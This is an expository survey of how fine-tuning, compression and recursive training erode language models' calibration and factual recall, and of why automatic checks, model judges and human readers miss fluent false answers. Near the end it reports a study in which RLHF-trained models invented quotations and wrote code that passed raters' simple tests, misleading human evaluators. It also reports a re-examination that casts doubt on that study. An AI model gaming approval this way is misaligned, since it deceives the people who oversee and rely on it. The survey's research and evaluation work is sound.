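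The table compares this with keeping the old temperature for several versions of the training loop. The truncated loss, from FORTIFAI, ignores tokens the model already predicts confidently, while focal loss gives them less weight. Reference answers are the correct answers supplied with the trivia questions.

| Training | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE, old temperature | ECE, entropy matched |
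|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated loss | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Matching the entropy worked almost as well as refitting the temperature on labelled questions. The two methods gave ECEs within 0.010 of each other for all but one of the training versions. The benefit was largest for versions that had made the model underconfident. One of these mixed in reference answers, a standard defence against model collapse. Measured from a calibrated start, it made the model far too underconfident, although its uncorrected ECE fell by 0.072, which would have made it look like an excellent remedy for overconfidence.

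Selecting training data by confidence may make a model more overconfident. After training on only the half of the answers it was surest of, the model was overconfident by 0.046, compared with −0.003 after training on a random half. The result for the selected half comes from one seed.

Changing the temperature can't fix a poor ranking. After recalibration, the AUROC was 0.699 for the standard loop and 0.750 for focal loss, so the advantage of focal loss came from training. Combining focal loss with recalibration gave both a better ranking and a reasonable ECE.

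Entropy matching has a more serious limit in the confidently wrong phase, because it assumes that the original level of uncertainty is still right. Suppose a model is calibrated at 57% accuracy and damage then lowers its accuracy to 40%. Matching the old entropy would return its average confidence to roughly 0.57, now 17 points too high. If damage had made the model appropriately less certain, the method would undo that change. Sumit and colleagues didn't face this problem because accuracy held steady in their loop. After a real loss of facts, a developer would need labelled questions again.

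### Lists of answers that should contain the right one

A system can give a list of possible answers instead of a single confidence score. The list should include the right answer, say, 90% of the time. The share of lists that include it is called coverage, and conformal prediction is a method for choosing how long the lists should be.

Suppose a developer has 19 multiple-choice questions with known answers and records the probability the model gives each right answer. The three lowest values are 0.04, 0.12 and 0.21. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the second-lowest of the 19 values, 0.12. If the model gives A 0.70, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05 on a new question, the list contains A and B, the options that reach the threshold. Over many repetitions, each with 19 new questions and one more to test, the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, provided the test questions resemble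 the 19 and the model stays the same.

Now suppose that fine-tuning makes the model sharper, so that it gives A 0.93, B 0.04, C 0.02 and D 0.01. With the old threshold, the list contains only A. If the right answer is B, the model's top choice was wrong both before and after fine-tuning, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the list no longer contains the right answer. Gao and Liu (2025) point out in *Model Uncertainty Quantification by Conformal Prediction in Continual Learning* that learning tasks one after another violates the condition behind the guarantee.

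Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured the resulting loss of coverage. They fine-tuned five models on sequences of tasks and kept the earlier thresholds. The largest gap between coverage and accuracy was in Llama-3 8B on GLUE, a set of sentence-classification tasks. Coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61, while accuracy ended within three points of its starting value. Across the models and seven sequences of classification tasks, the average loss was 20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 points of accuracy. The study describes this as a model "becoming confidently wrong before it is becoming broadly wrong".

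Methods that protect accuracy did little for coverage. On a mixed sequence of tasks, retraining Llama-3 8B on a small store of old examples limited its accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but the model still lost 22.8 points of coverage. Shihab and colleagues propose calibration replay, which stores 200 labelled examples from each task and never trains on them. After every update, the developer runs the new model on these examples to set a new threshold for each task. This reduced the average coverage loss to 1.5 points.

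| Method, for Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence | Coverage lost |
|---|---|
| Old threshold | 33.1 points |
| New threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| New temperature for each task | 11.4 points |
| One new threshold for all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| Calibration replay | 1.8 points |

Calibration replay restores coverage, the share of lists that contain the right answer, but it can do so by making the lists longer. A model that has forgotten everything could still reach 90% coverage by listing nearly every option. Shihab and colleagues report coverage but not list length, so their results don't show how informative the lists remained.

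Their most dramatic example also involves a task the model had never done well. In a six-task run, Pythia-1.4B was tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. Its coverage on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while accuracy changed by two points. But MNLI has three possible answers, and accuracy before the tuning was 30%, slightly below chance. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, it was 39%. Accuracy has little room to fall on such tasks. The example does show the model's guesses going from low confidence to high confidence.

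### When models learn new facts

Fine-tuning on facts can weaken a model's judgement of what it knows. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They use the psychological term "feeling of knowing" only for this measurable judgement and make no claim about experience.

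After fine-tuning on factual questions, all seven models answered more questions correctly, by 2 to 12 percentage points. In six of the seven, the yes-or-no judgement became worse at separating the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The largest fall in AUROC was from 0.739 to 0.519, in Qwen2.5-3B. The other five falls were between 0.016 and 0.042, and two of those models had started near chance, so they had little room to fall. The count of six therefore makes the decline look stronger than it was. Some models more often classified questions they could answer as ones they couldn't, while the largest Qwen model more often did the reverse.

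A more detailed experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training questions | 68.0% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy on the other questions | 67.2% | 54.6% |
| AUROC of the yes-or-no judgement, other questions | 0.688 | 0.519 |
| AUROC of answer probability, other questions | 0.730 | 0.541 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.7% | 71.3% |

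On questions outside the training set, the model became less accurate, and its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, it claimed to know the answer to 68% of the questions it got wrong. Afterwards, it claimed to know the answer to nearly every question. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing a model lose facts along with the confidence signal that could have revealed the loss. Results on the training questions and MMLU both improved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

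The complete breakdown was probably not typical. Fu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning three times with slightly different settings. Accuracy on the other questions fell even further, to about 52%, but the AUROC of the judgement averaged 0.627, so those models kept some ability to distinguish questions they could answer from those they couldn't.

The team could restore the judgement by training it separately on versions of the model saved as it learned the facts. In the main run, this training and a further stage of reward training raised the AUROC to 0.809. A judgement trained only once became outdated, as an old conformal threshold does. After three rounds of new facts, it classified 75% of the questions the model got wrong as known, compared with 20% for a judgement retrained in every round.

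Even the retrained judgement could be too confident when a model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Fu and colleagues collected 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly 16 times out of 16. The average score for "yes" was 0.41 on questions where the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 where at least 80% of them were identical. If a damaged model settles on one false answer, as Gemma did on the Cortés question, asking whether it knows the answer may give false reassurance.

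A model's accuracy can also drop without a matching drop in its stated confidence. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell by 13.9 points, and the Brier score for its stated confidence rose by 14.7 points (0.147 on the usual scale). If a model always states 100% confidence, each point of accuracy it loses adds exactly one point to its Brier score, so this result is about what one would expect if Qwen3-4B's stated confidence had stayed near 100%.

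Another explanation is possible. Prashant and colleagues also slowed training whenever the model's errors were large. Accuracy then fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score still rose by 9.1. Most of that rise must have come from changes in the stated percentages, so fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence less reliable even when the model keeps most of its facts.

It is hard to predict in general whether calibration will get better or worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and tracked 12 kinds of confidence score. The study calls its measure calibration, but the measure is how well confidence ranks answers by quality. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence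 of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it denied this, with a confidence of 0.70.

Scores based on probabilities tended to become overconfident, while scores based on agreement between several outputs tended to become underconfident. Two developers using different kinds of score could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same fine-tuned model.

### Does calibration fail before accuracy?

Shihab and colleagues argue that calibration can fall before accuracy does, and Sumit and colleagues designed their study to test this. Before their main runs, Sumit's team wrote down what would count as support, including a minimum change of 0.02 in calibration. One of the three seeds met the standard, and the other two were inconclusive because the change was too small. Accuracy never fell in any run, so the experiment can't show which of the two falls first.

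The planned test gave a weak result partly because it used uncorrected calibration scores. The later analysis, from a calibrated start, showed a clear rise in overconfidence at constant accuracy. But the team chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than a successful planned test would have.

Shihab's evidence has a different weakness. By the end of a sequence, coverage had fallen 31 points and accuracy 3, but these totals don't show which fell first. For the order of events, the study relies mainly on step-by-step results like those for Pythia-1.4B, where accuracy on several tasks was near or below chance from the start. Coverage with an old threshold is also more sensitive than accuracy by construction, because it responds to any shift in the probabilities, whereas accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the most probable.

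The two studies agree on the narrower point that a model's confidence can become less trustworthy while its accuracy looks stable. That would be a separate stage before the confidently wrong phase, in which the model makes the same number of errors but is more certain about them. Neither study shows that a loss of facts follows.

The evidence for the other patterns is also scattered. Accuracy and confidence seem to have fallen together on the mudras question and in Martra's pruned models, while Wang and Bagci found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. Answers lost to compression kept moderate confidence. These studies used different kinds of damage and different measures of confidence, so they can't establish a common order in which accuracy and confidence decline.

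Sumit and colleagues already have most of the setup for a better test. They would need to add open factual questions and continue the loop until accuracy on those questions had clearly fallen.

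## Why automatic checks miss false but well-formed answers

A program can recognize gibberish, such as a phrase repeated forty times, without knowing what the user asked. To recognize that "Escaping oppression at home" is false, it would have to compare the answer with the passage or with history, and most automatic checks don't. They look at the wording, the format or the model's own probabilities, and a false answer can score as well as a true one on all three.

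Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a theoretical version of this. Their detector reads an endless list of true statements and must eventually settle whether a given model ever produces false ones. Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and the model produces every whole number. A detector that has seen 1 to 100 can't tell whether 101 is false or just hasn't come up yet, and a longer list doesn't help. They proved that the same problem arises for most collections of possible truths. If the list also includes false statements, labeled as false, a detector can always succeed, because it will eventually reach any false statement the model produces. But such a list eventually labels every possible statement as true or false.

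### How many answers a check needs

If 20% of a model's outputs are garbled, the chance that a batch of 20 contains at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. One garbled output is enough to start an investigation. But undamaged models also give false answers, so a developer has to compare error rates to tell whether a model has lost facts.

Suppose that accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The developer tests each version on its own random sample of questions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of questions for each version is

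n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the chance of detection. Someone also has to know the right answers to all 5,800 questions.

Asking both versions the same questions reduces this number a lot, because most answers stay right or stay wrong and add no noise to the comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and uses only the questions on which exactly one version is right. If f is the share of such questions, the developer needs about

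n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / 0.03²

| Design | Questions on which exactly one version is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | – | 2,900 for each version |
| Same questions | 5% | 440 |
| Same questions | 10% | 870 |
| Same questions | 20% | 1,740 |

In the 10% case, about 57 answers would change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Without a real decline, the two counts would be roughly equal.

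A model's answers can change without the model being damaged. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B, or ran it on other hardware or software, rounding differences changed 1.3–2.8% of its answers between right and wrong. With a 4-bit version, 12.6% changed. Using about 25,000 questions, they clearly detected a drop of 0.79 points in this model. They also count a drop of 0.29 points in a larger Llama as detected, but the evidence is weak because they accepted a positive result from any of three tests, and the lowest p-value, 0.025, would not be significant after correcting for three tests.

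They also propose shortening tests by removing questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong in ten slightly randomized runs. On a set of 12,032 questions, this removed almost half but kept 86–89% of those whose answers changed under two kinds of quantization. This is risky if the aim is to find the confidently wrong phase, because it can remove questions that a model at first answers correctly with near certainty. Gemma did so on the Cortés question, so the procedure would very probably have removed the clearest example of the phase.

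### Checks on wording and format

Perplexity on a model's own text can look normal while the model is collapsing. In Keisha and colleagues' run with purely synthetic text, it stayed stable from generation 5 to 10, while perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose sharply. With 25% synthetic text, it fell at first, which looks like an improvement, and rose only later.

Perplexity on real text is a better warning, but it averages over all tokens, and few of them state facts. If one token in 50 carries a fact, and a model's probability for those tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while nothing else changes, perplexity rises by a factor of 8^(1/50), or about 1.04. A perplexity of 20 would rise only to 20.8, even though the model had lost most of the facts in the text. Two of the compressed versions of Llama that Wu and colleagues tested had the same perplexity but very different losses of recall.

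A gibberish classifier should rate "Escaping oppression at home" as clean, because it is ordinary English. Comparing the output with a reference answer should work better, depending on the method of comparison. Keisha and colleagues used an entailment model to estimate whether each response followed logically from the correct answer. With 25% and 50% synthetic text, the scores declined steadily. With 100%, they rose again late in the run, when the model was producing gibberish. The team thinks this happened because long gibberish shared words with the correct answers by chance. A developer who plotted only this score would think the worst models were recovering. The measure can also penalize good answers, since a correct response that adds a detail doesn't strictly follow from a short reference.

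Format validators in business software also miss wrong answers that are well formed. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract information from supplied texts into JSON with a required structure. One model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", and the output passed every structural check. The table shows three of the models.

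| Model | Valid output | Correct fields | Entirely correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 98.7% | 74.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.3% | 77.8% | 46.1% |

A developer who chose between the last two models by validity would pick the less accurate one. Some answers were marked wrong only for their wording, such as "United States" where the reference has "American". The models were also undamaged and were reading a supplied text, so the scores show how much a validator can miss, not how much knowledge a model has lost.

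Multiple-choice benchmarks use an answer key, but they test whether a model can recognize the right answer when it is listed. In several of the pruning and fine-tuning experiments, models lost the ability to recall facts before the ability to recognize them, so these benchmarks can miss the early losses. Calibration scores can also mislead, because expected calibration error (ECE) sometimes improves while a compressed model's performance collapses.

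### Asking another model

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers. This works well if the judge is given the correct answer as a reference. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the reference answer agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of a sample of answers, depending on the type of question. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often followed their own knowledge when researchers swapped the reference for a different answer. The same could happen with genuine references on obscure or recently changed facts, where a judge's own knowledge is most likely to be wrong.

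Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested four judge models with 4 to 14 billion weights. Each judge abstained when its confidence was below a threshold, set so that at most 20% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. On PopQA, the open questions that Wu and colleagues also used, only 3–21% of the judges' verdicts met the threshold. This rose to 35–100% when the judges could read three web search results in uncertain cases. With a stricter limit of 5% wrong verdicts, no judge had more than 19% of its verdicts accepted, even with search.

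Larger judges would presumably know more. The 20% limit also covers both accepting false answers and rejecting true ones, so a judge could meet it on a set of mostly false answers by rejecting nearly everything. In practice, though, judges are better at confirming right answers than at catching wrong ones, according to *Do Before You Judge* (2025).

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

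n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judged correctly 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A panel of strong judges may therefore accept the same plausible but false answer.

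### Detectors based on confidence and agreement

Other detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model that gave the answer. The best-known one samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares, called semantic entropy. If ten answers split six to four, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all ten have the same meaning, it is 0, and the detector treats the answer as reliable.

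Checking whether repeated samples agree fails when a model repeats the same error. Gemma's false answer to the Cortés question reached a probability of 0.982. If Gemma had that chance of giving the answer each time, ten samples would all agree on it 83% of the time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on this kind of error. It called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's top answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four undamaged models on two sets of questions. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, using answers already marked right or wrong.

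| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, with a second model's activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition, because the team selected errors on which the samples agreed. The other rows are more informative. Answer probability was little better than chance, and even the probes became less accurate. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, so self-consistent errors become a larger share of the total as models improve.

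A second model helped because it often didn't make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the shared errors of the frontier judges because open questions have many possible wrong answers, while those judges chose between two responses, so any two that were wrong had to pick the same one.

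Estimates of how often a model repeats the same error depend on how "the same" is defined. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's false answers on a reading test, all ten samples were identical. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) instead grouped answers by similarity of meaning. All samples fell into one group for 39% of the false answers on a set of ambiguous questions and for 99% on financial summaries. The 99% is probably too high, because the software that compares answers can rate two long summaries as nearly identical even when they differ in one figure. On those summaries, with GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, but a finer measure of similarity reached 0.75, so the samples did differ in ways that helped detect false answers.

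Token probabilities catch some, but not all, of the errors that agreement misses. Pawar and colleagues found that 21–56% of the false answers in a single group had lower uncertainty than the median correct answer. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9–43% of the false answers that models gave despite knowing the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that some high-certainty errors recur across different settings, so they aren't random slips that a second attempt would correct.

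Long answers add another difficulty, because one false statement makes the next ones easier to predict. For example, once a model has given a person the wrong profession, an invented career follows naturally. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. It was 28–34% lower on claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim, and there were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims. A detector based on semantic entropy is therefore most sensitive to the first error in a run and misses more of the later ones.

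None of these studies used deliberately damaged models. If damage makes a model guess at lost facts, semantic entropy should still work. But if damage makes the model drift towards one false answer, as in the toy model, semantic entropy will fail more often as the damage grows. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that comparing answers with external evidence is the most direct way to detect errors that come from wrong knowledge.

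### Tests that expose the phase

The most reliable test is to ask the model a fixed set of questions, whose answers people have verified, before and after every change. At five minutes per question, verifying 870 answers would take about 73 hours. The developer can then reuse the set, as long as the questions stay out of the training data and the correct answers don't change.

The question set should mix obscure facts, which in theory recursive training threatens most, with well-known ones, which compression sometimes damages more. The intact model must answer enough of the questions correctly for a drop to be measurable. But if the developer keeps only the questions the model answered correctly, its score starts at 100% and can only fall, and random variation alone can lower it. The developer can avoid this by choosing the questions with one run and measuring the starting accuracy with another.

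The questions should be open-ended. A model judge with the verified answers can do most of the grading, but a 2% error rate is large compared with a 3-point drop, especially if the judge makes more mistakes with one version's style. A person should therefore read the answers that were graded right for one version and wrong for the other. If that happens on 10% of 870 questions, there are only 87 to check. Reading them also catches correct answers in an unexpected form.

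Other tests are needed to tell the confidently wrong phase from a general decline.

| Test, before and after the change | Result in a confidently wrong phase | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions with verified answers | Accuracy falls | Verifying answers, reading changed ones |
| The same facts as multiple choice | Accuracy may hold or fall less | Writing plausible wrong options |
| Grammar pairs such as BLiMP | Scores hold | Computing time |
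| Requested format, with no software enforcing it | Adherence holds | Computing time |
| Probability of the wrong answers, with the same prompts | Stays high | Access to probabilities |

Outsiders rarely get the information in the last row. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none reported calibration.

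A developer can also measure variety across many outputs without an answer key. This check would have exposed the near-identical medical reports. In the third experiment by Keisha and colleagues, the entropy of the generated text fell from 4.2 to 2.5 with general training text, which is like going from 67 equally common tokens to 12. With religion text, it fell only from 3.5 to 3.3. Low variety is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that answers are false, and a model that gives a different false answer to every question would pass.

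### Screening the training data

SynthSentry, which Myakala and colleagues released in September 2026, is meant to catch the problem before training. It estimates how much of a text collection came from language models using three statistics: the variety of words, the share of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It combines these into a measure of the collection's distance from a sample of clean human text.

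The early results are encouraging, but the tests were very small. AUROC for telling generated documents from human ones was 0.82–0.96, even when the scoring models were unrelated to the generator. Each comparison used 12 documents of each kind, and repeated runs differed by 0.05 to 0.15. In another test, on handwritten repetitive text, word variety alone ranked collections by their synthetic share slightly better than the combined score did (a correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.93).

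The false alarm rate depended on how the team set the threshold. With a simple method and a target rate of 5%, the tool wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. Setting the threshold by resampling a separate set of clean text brought the rate to 4–7% in every subject area. Most of these samples came from templates, so real contracts and medical notes could give different results.

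Running the three scoring models on a single processor core took 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens, or roughly five to ten months. Using them only on borderline text would cut that time by about 62%. Graphics processors would probably cut it much more, but the team had none to test.

Removing suspicious text can also remove facts. To test fact learning, the team took a largely synthetic collection of text that also stated eight invented facts, deleted the most suspicious parts, and trained a small model on the rest. Deleting up to 60% of the text didn't change how many facts the model learned. Deleting 75% removed two or three of the eight statements, and the model's recall fell. The synthetic text had done no harm, so the test couldn't show any benefit from removing it.

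None of the synthetic text came from a recursive loop, so nobody yet knows whether SynthSentry can detect the text that would cause a confidently wrong phase. SynthSentry also estimates where text came from, not whether it is true, so an accurate summary by a language model could raise the score and a false article by a person could pass.

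## What readers notice and what deployed systems show

When automatic checks miss a false answer, the reader has to catch it, and many readers look for the wrong signs. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of surveyed users said they had encountered false answers from a language model, and more than half of that group said poor content quality gave the answers away. Such readers would have little to notice in answers from a model in the confidently wrong phase. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers recognized fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

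Researchers have mostly studied what readers notice by using undamaged models or false answers they produced on purpose. The results apply to a damaged model only if its errors look much like the ones in those studies.

### Length and assured wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person rated 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' normal explanations. The table gives the AUROC of two kinds of confidence.

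| Model and questions | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities gave useful warning of errors, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which may be partly due to the study's design. The team chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time, and a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

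In the second experiment, the other 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest version was a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Every question appeared about equally often in each version, so the answers were equally accurate. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length matters as if it doesn't. The extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

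Readers responded strongly to doubt, and "I am not sure" lowered their confidence far more reliably than length raised it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I would answer it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". People therefore heed expressions of doubt, but they usually rely on an answer stated without any.

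Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its probabilities, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. Across those experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Matching the wording to the probabilities also helps only if the probabilities are informative. For Gemma's answer to the Cortés question, the matched wording would have been "I am sure".

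Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven answers, sound reasoning was followed by a planted false conclusion. Participants caught an estimated 25% of these errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones, so longer answers weren't always more convincing. With seven errors spread over three lengths, each estimate rests on two or three questions, and some questions may have been easier. The low overall rate is more informative, because the reasoning above each false conclusion contradicted it.

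### Explanations for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested readers who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy and recall that the paper reports.

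| What the group saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An explanation of why it is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was highest in the group that saw no explanation. These results are more favorable than the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them.

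Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against an answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 11-point difference from the one-sided explanation has a standard error of about 7 points. A larger study could easily show a smaller benefit.

### Trust in a model with a good record

People who use a chatbot every day bring expectations from earlier answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students hold four conversations with an advisor that was either right every time or wrong every time, and then a fifth on a new question. The advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. In the third experiment, with 420 students, half of them advised by conversation, the fifth question was the one each student had answered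 correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students in the conversation groups gave up their correct answer.

| | Four right answers before | Four wrong answers before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned it | 38% | 48% |

The 67% figure best matches the situation of someone whose chatbot has deteriorated. These students had checked the advisor's record and found it perfect, and two-thirds of them then abandoned a correct answer they had felt sure of. Students who received feedback on four bad answers mostly stopped taking the advice. Without feedback, a bad record didn't protect students, and the 10-point difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance.

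In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 students answered final questions they were unsure about. The advisor persuaded 90% of them after giving four right answers and 89% after giving four wrong ones. The students rated the bad advisor as wrong more often (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), so some had noticed a problem but followed the advice anyway.

These rates are probably higher than a damaged model would achieve. GPT-4.5 was arguing skillfully for errors it could have recognized, and when the third experiment replaced conversation with a one-line hint, the share of students persuaded fell from 42% to 17%. A model that has lost facts may also be worse at defending false claims. The students also had some ability to tell when the advisor was wrong. On the first question, before the advisor had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when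 it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident about those questions, which suggests that knowledge of the subject helps.

### What human approval rewards

Developers use people's ratings to evaluate and train models, so errors that raters miss can affect the next model. In an early example, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) fine-tuned weaker models on ChatGPT's answers, and human evaluators rated the results highly. The imitation models wrote fluent, confident and well-structured answers, but their factual accuracy remained weak. On Natural Questions, models trained on broad imitation data did no better than before or got worse. More imitation data made their style still more like ChatGPT's. The raters faced the same problem as in the confidently wrong phase, because the answers were well written but factually weak. However, these models had never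 known most of the missing facts, whereas models in that phase lose facts they once knew.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes the problem worse. In such training, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model learns to score well with it. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had up to three minutes to judge each answer. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers from before the training and 65.1% of those from after it. With a more general reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Ten programming students, given ten minutes per program, judged code in the same way, and the share of faulty programs they accepted was 18.3 percentage points higher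 after training. The models hardly became more accurate, but they had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the raters' simple tests.

The time limit matters because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which few people could read in three minutes. Raters had to rely on whatever evidence the model quoted, so the invented quotations misled them.

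A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the training. They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the setting with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human ratings.

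The raters did have the stories, so their judgments remain good evidence that people in a hurry accept wrong answers that come with convincing arguments. The rerun makes it much less certain that ordinary training on approval produces a model that gives such answers. Llama 3.1 is also an old model now, so we can't conclude much from either result about training at the leading companies.

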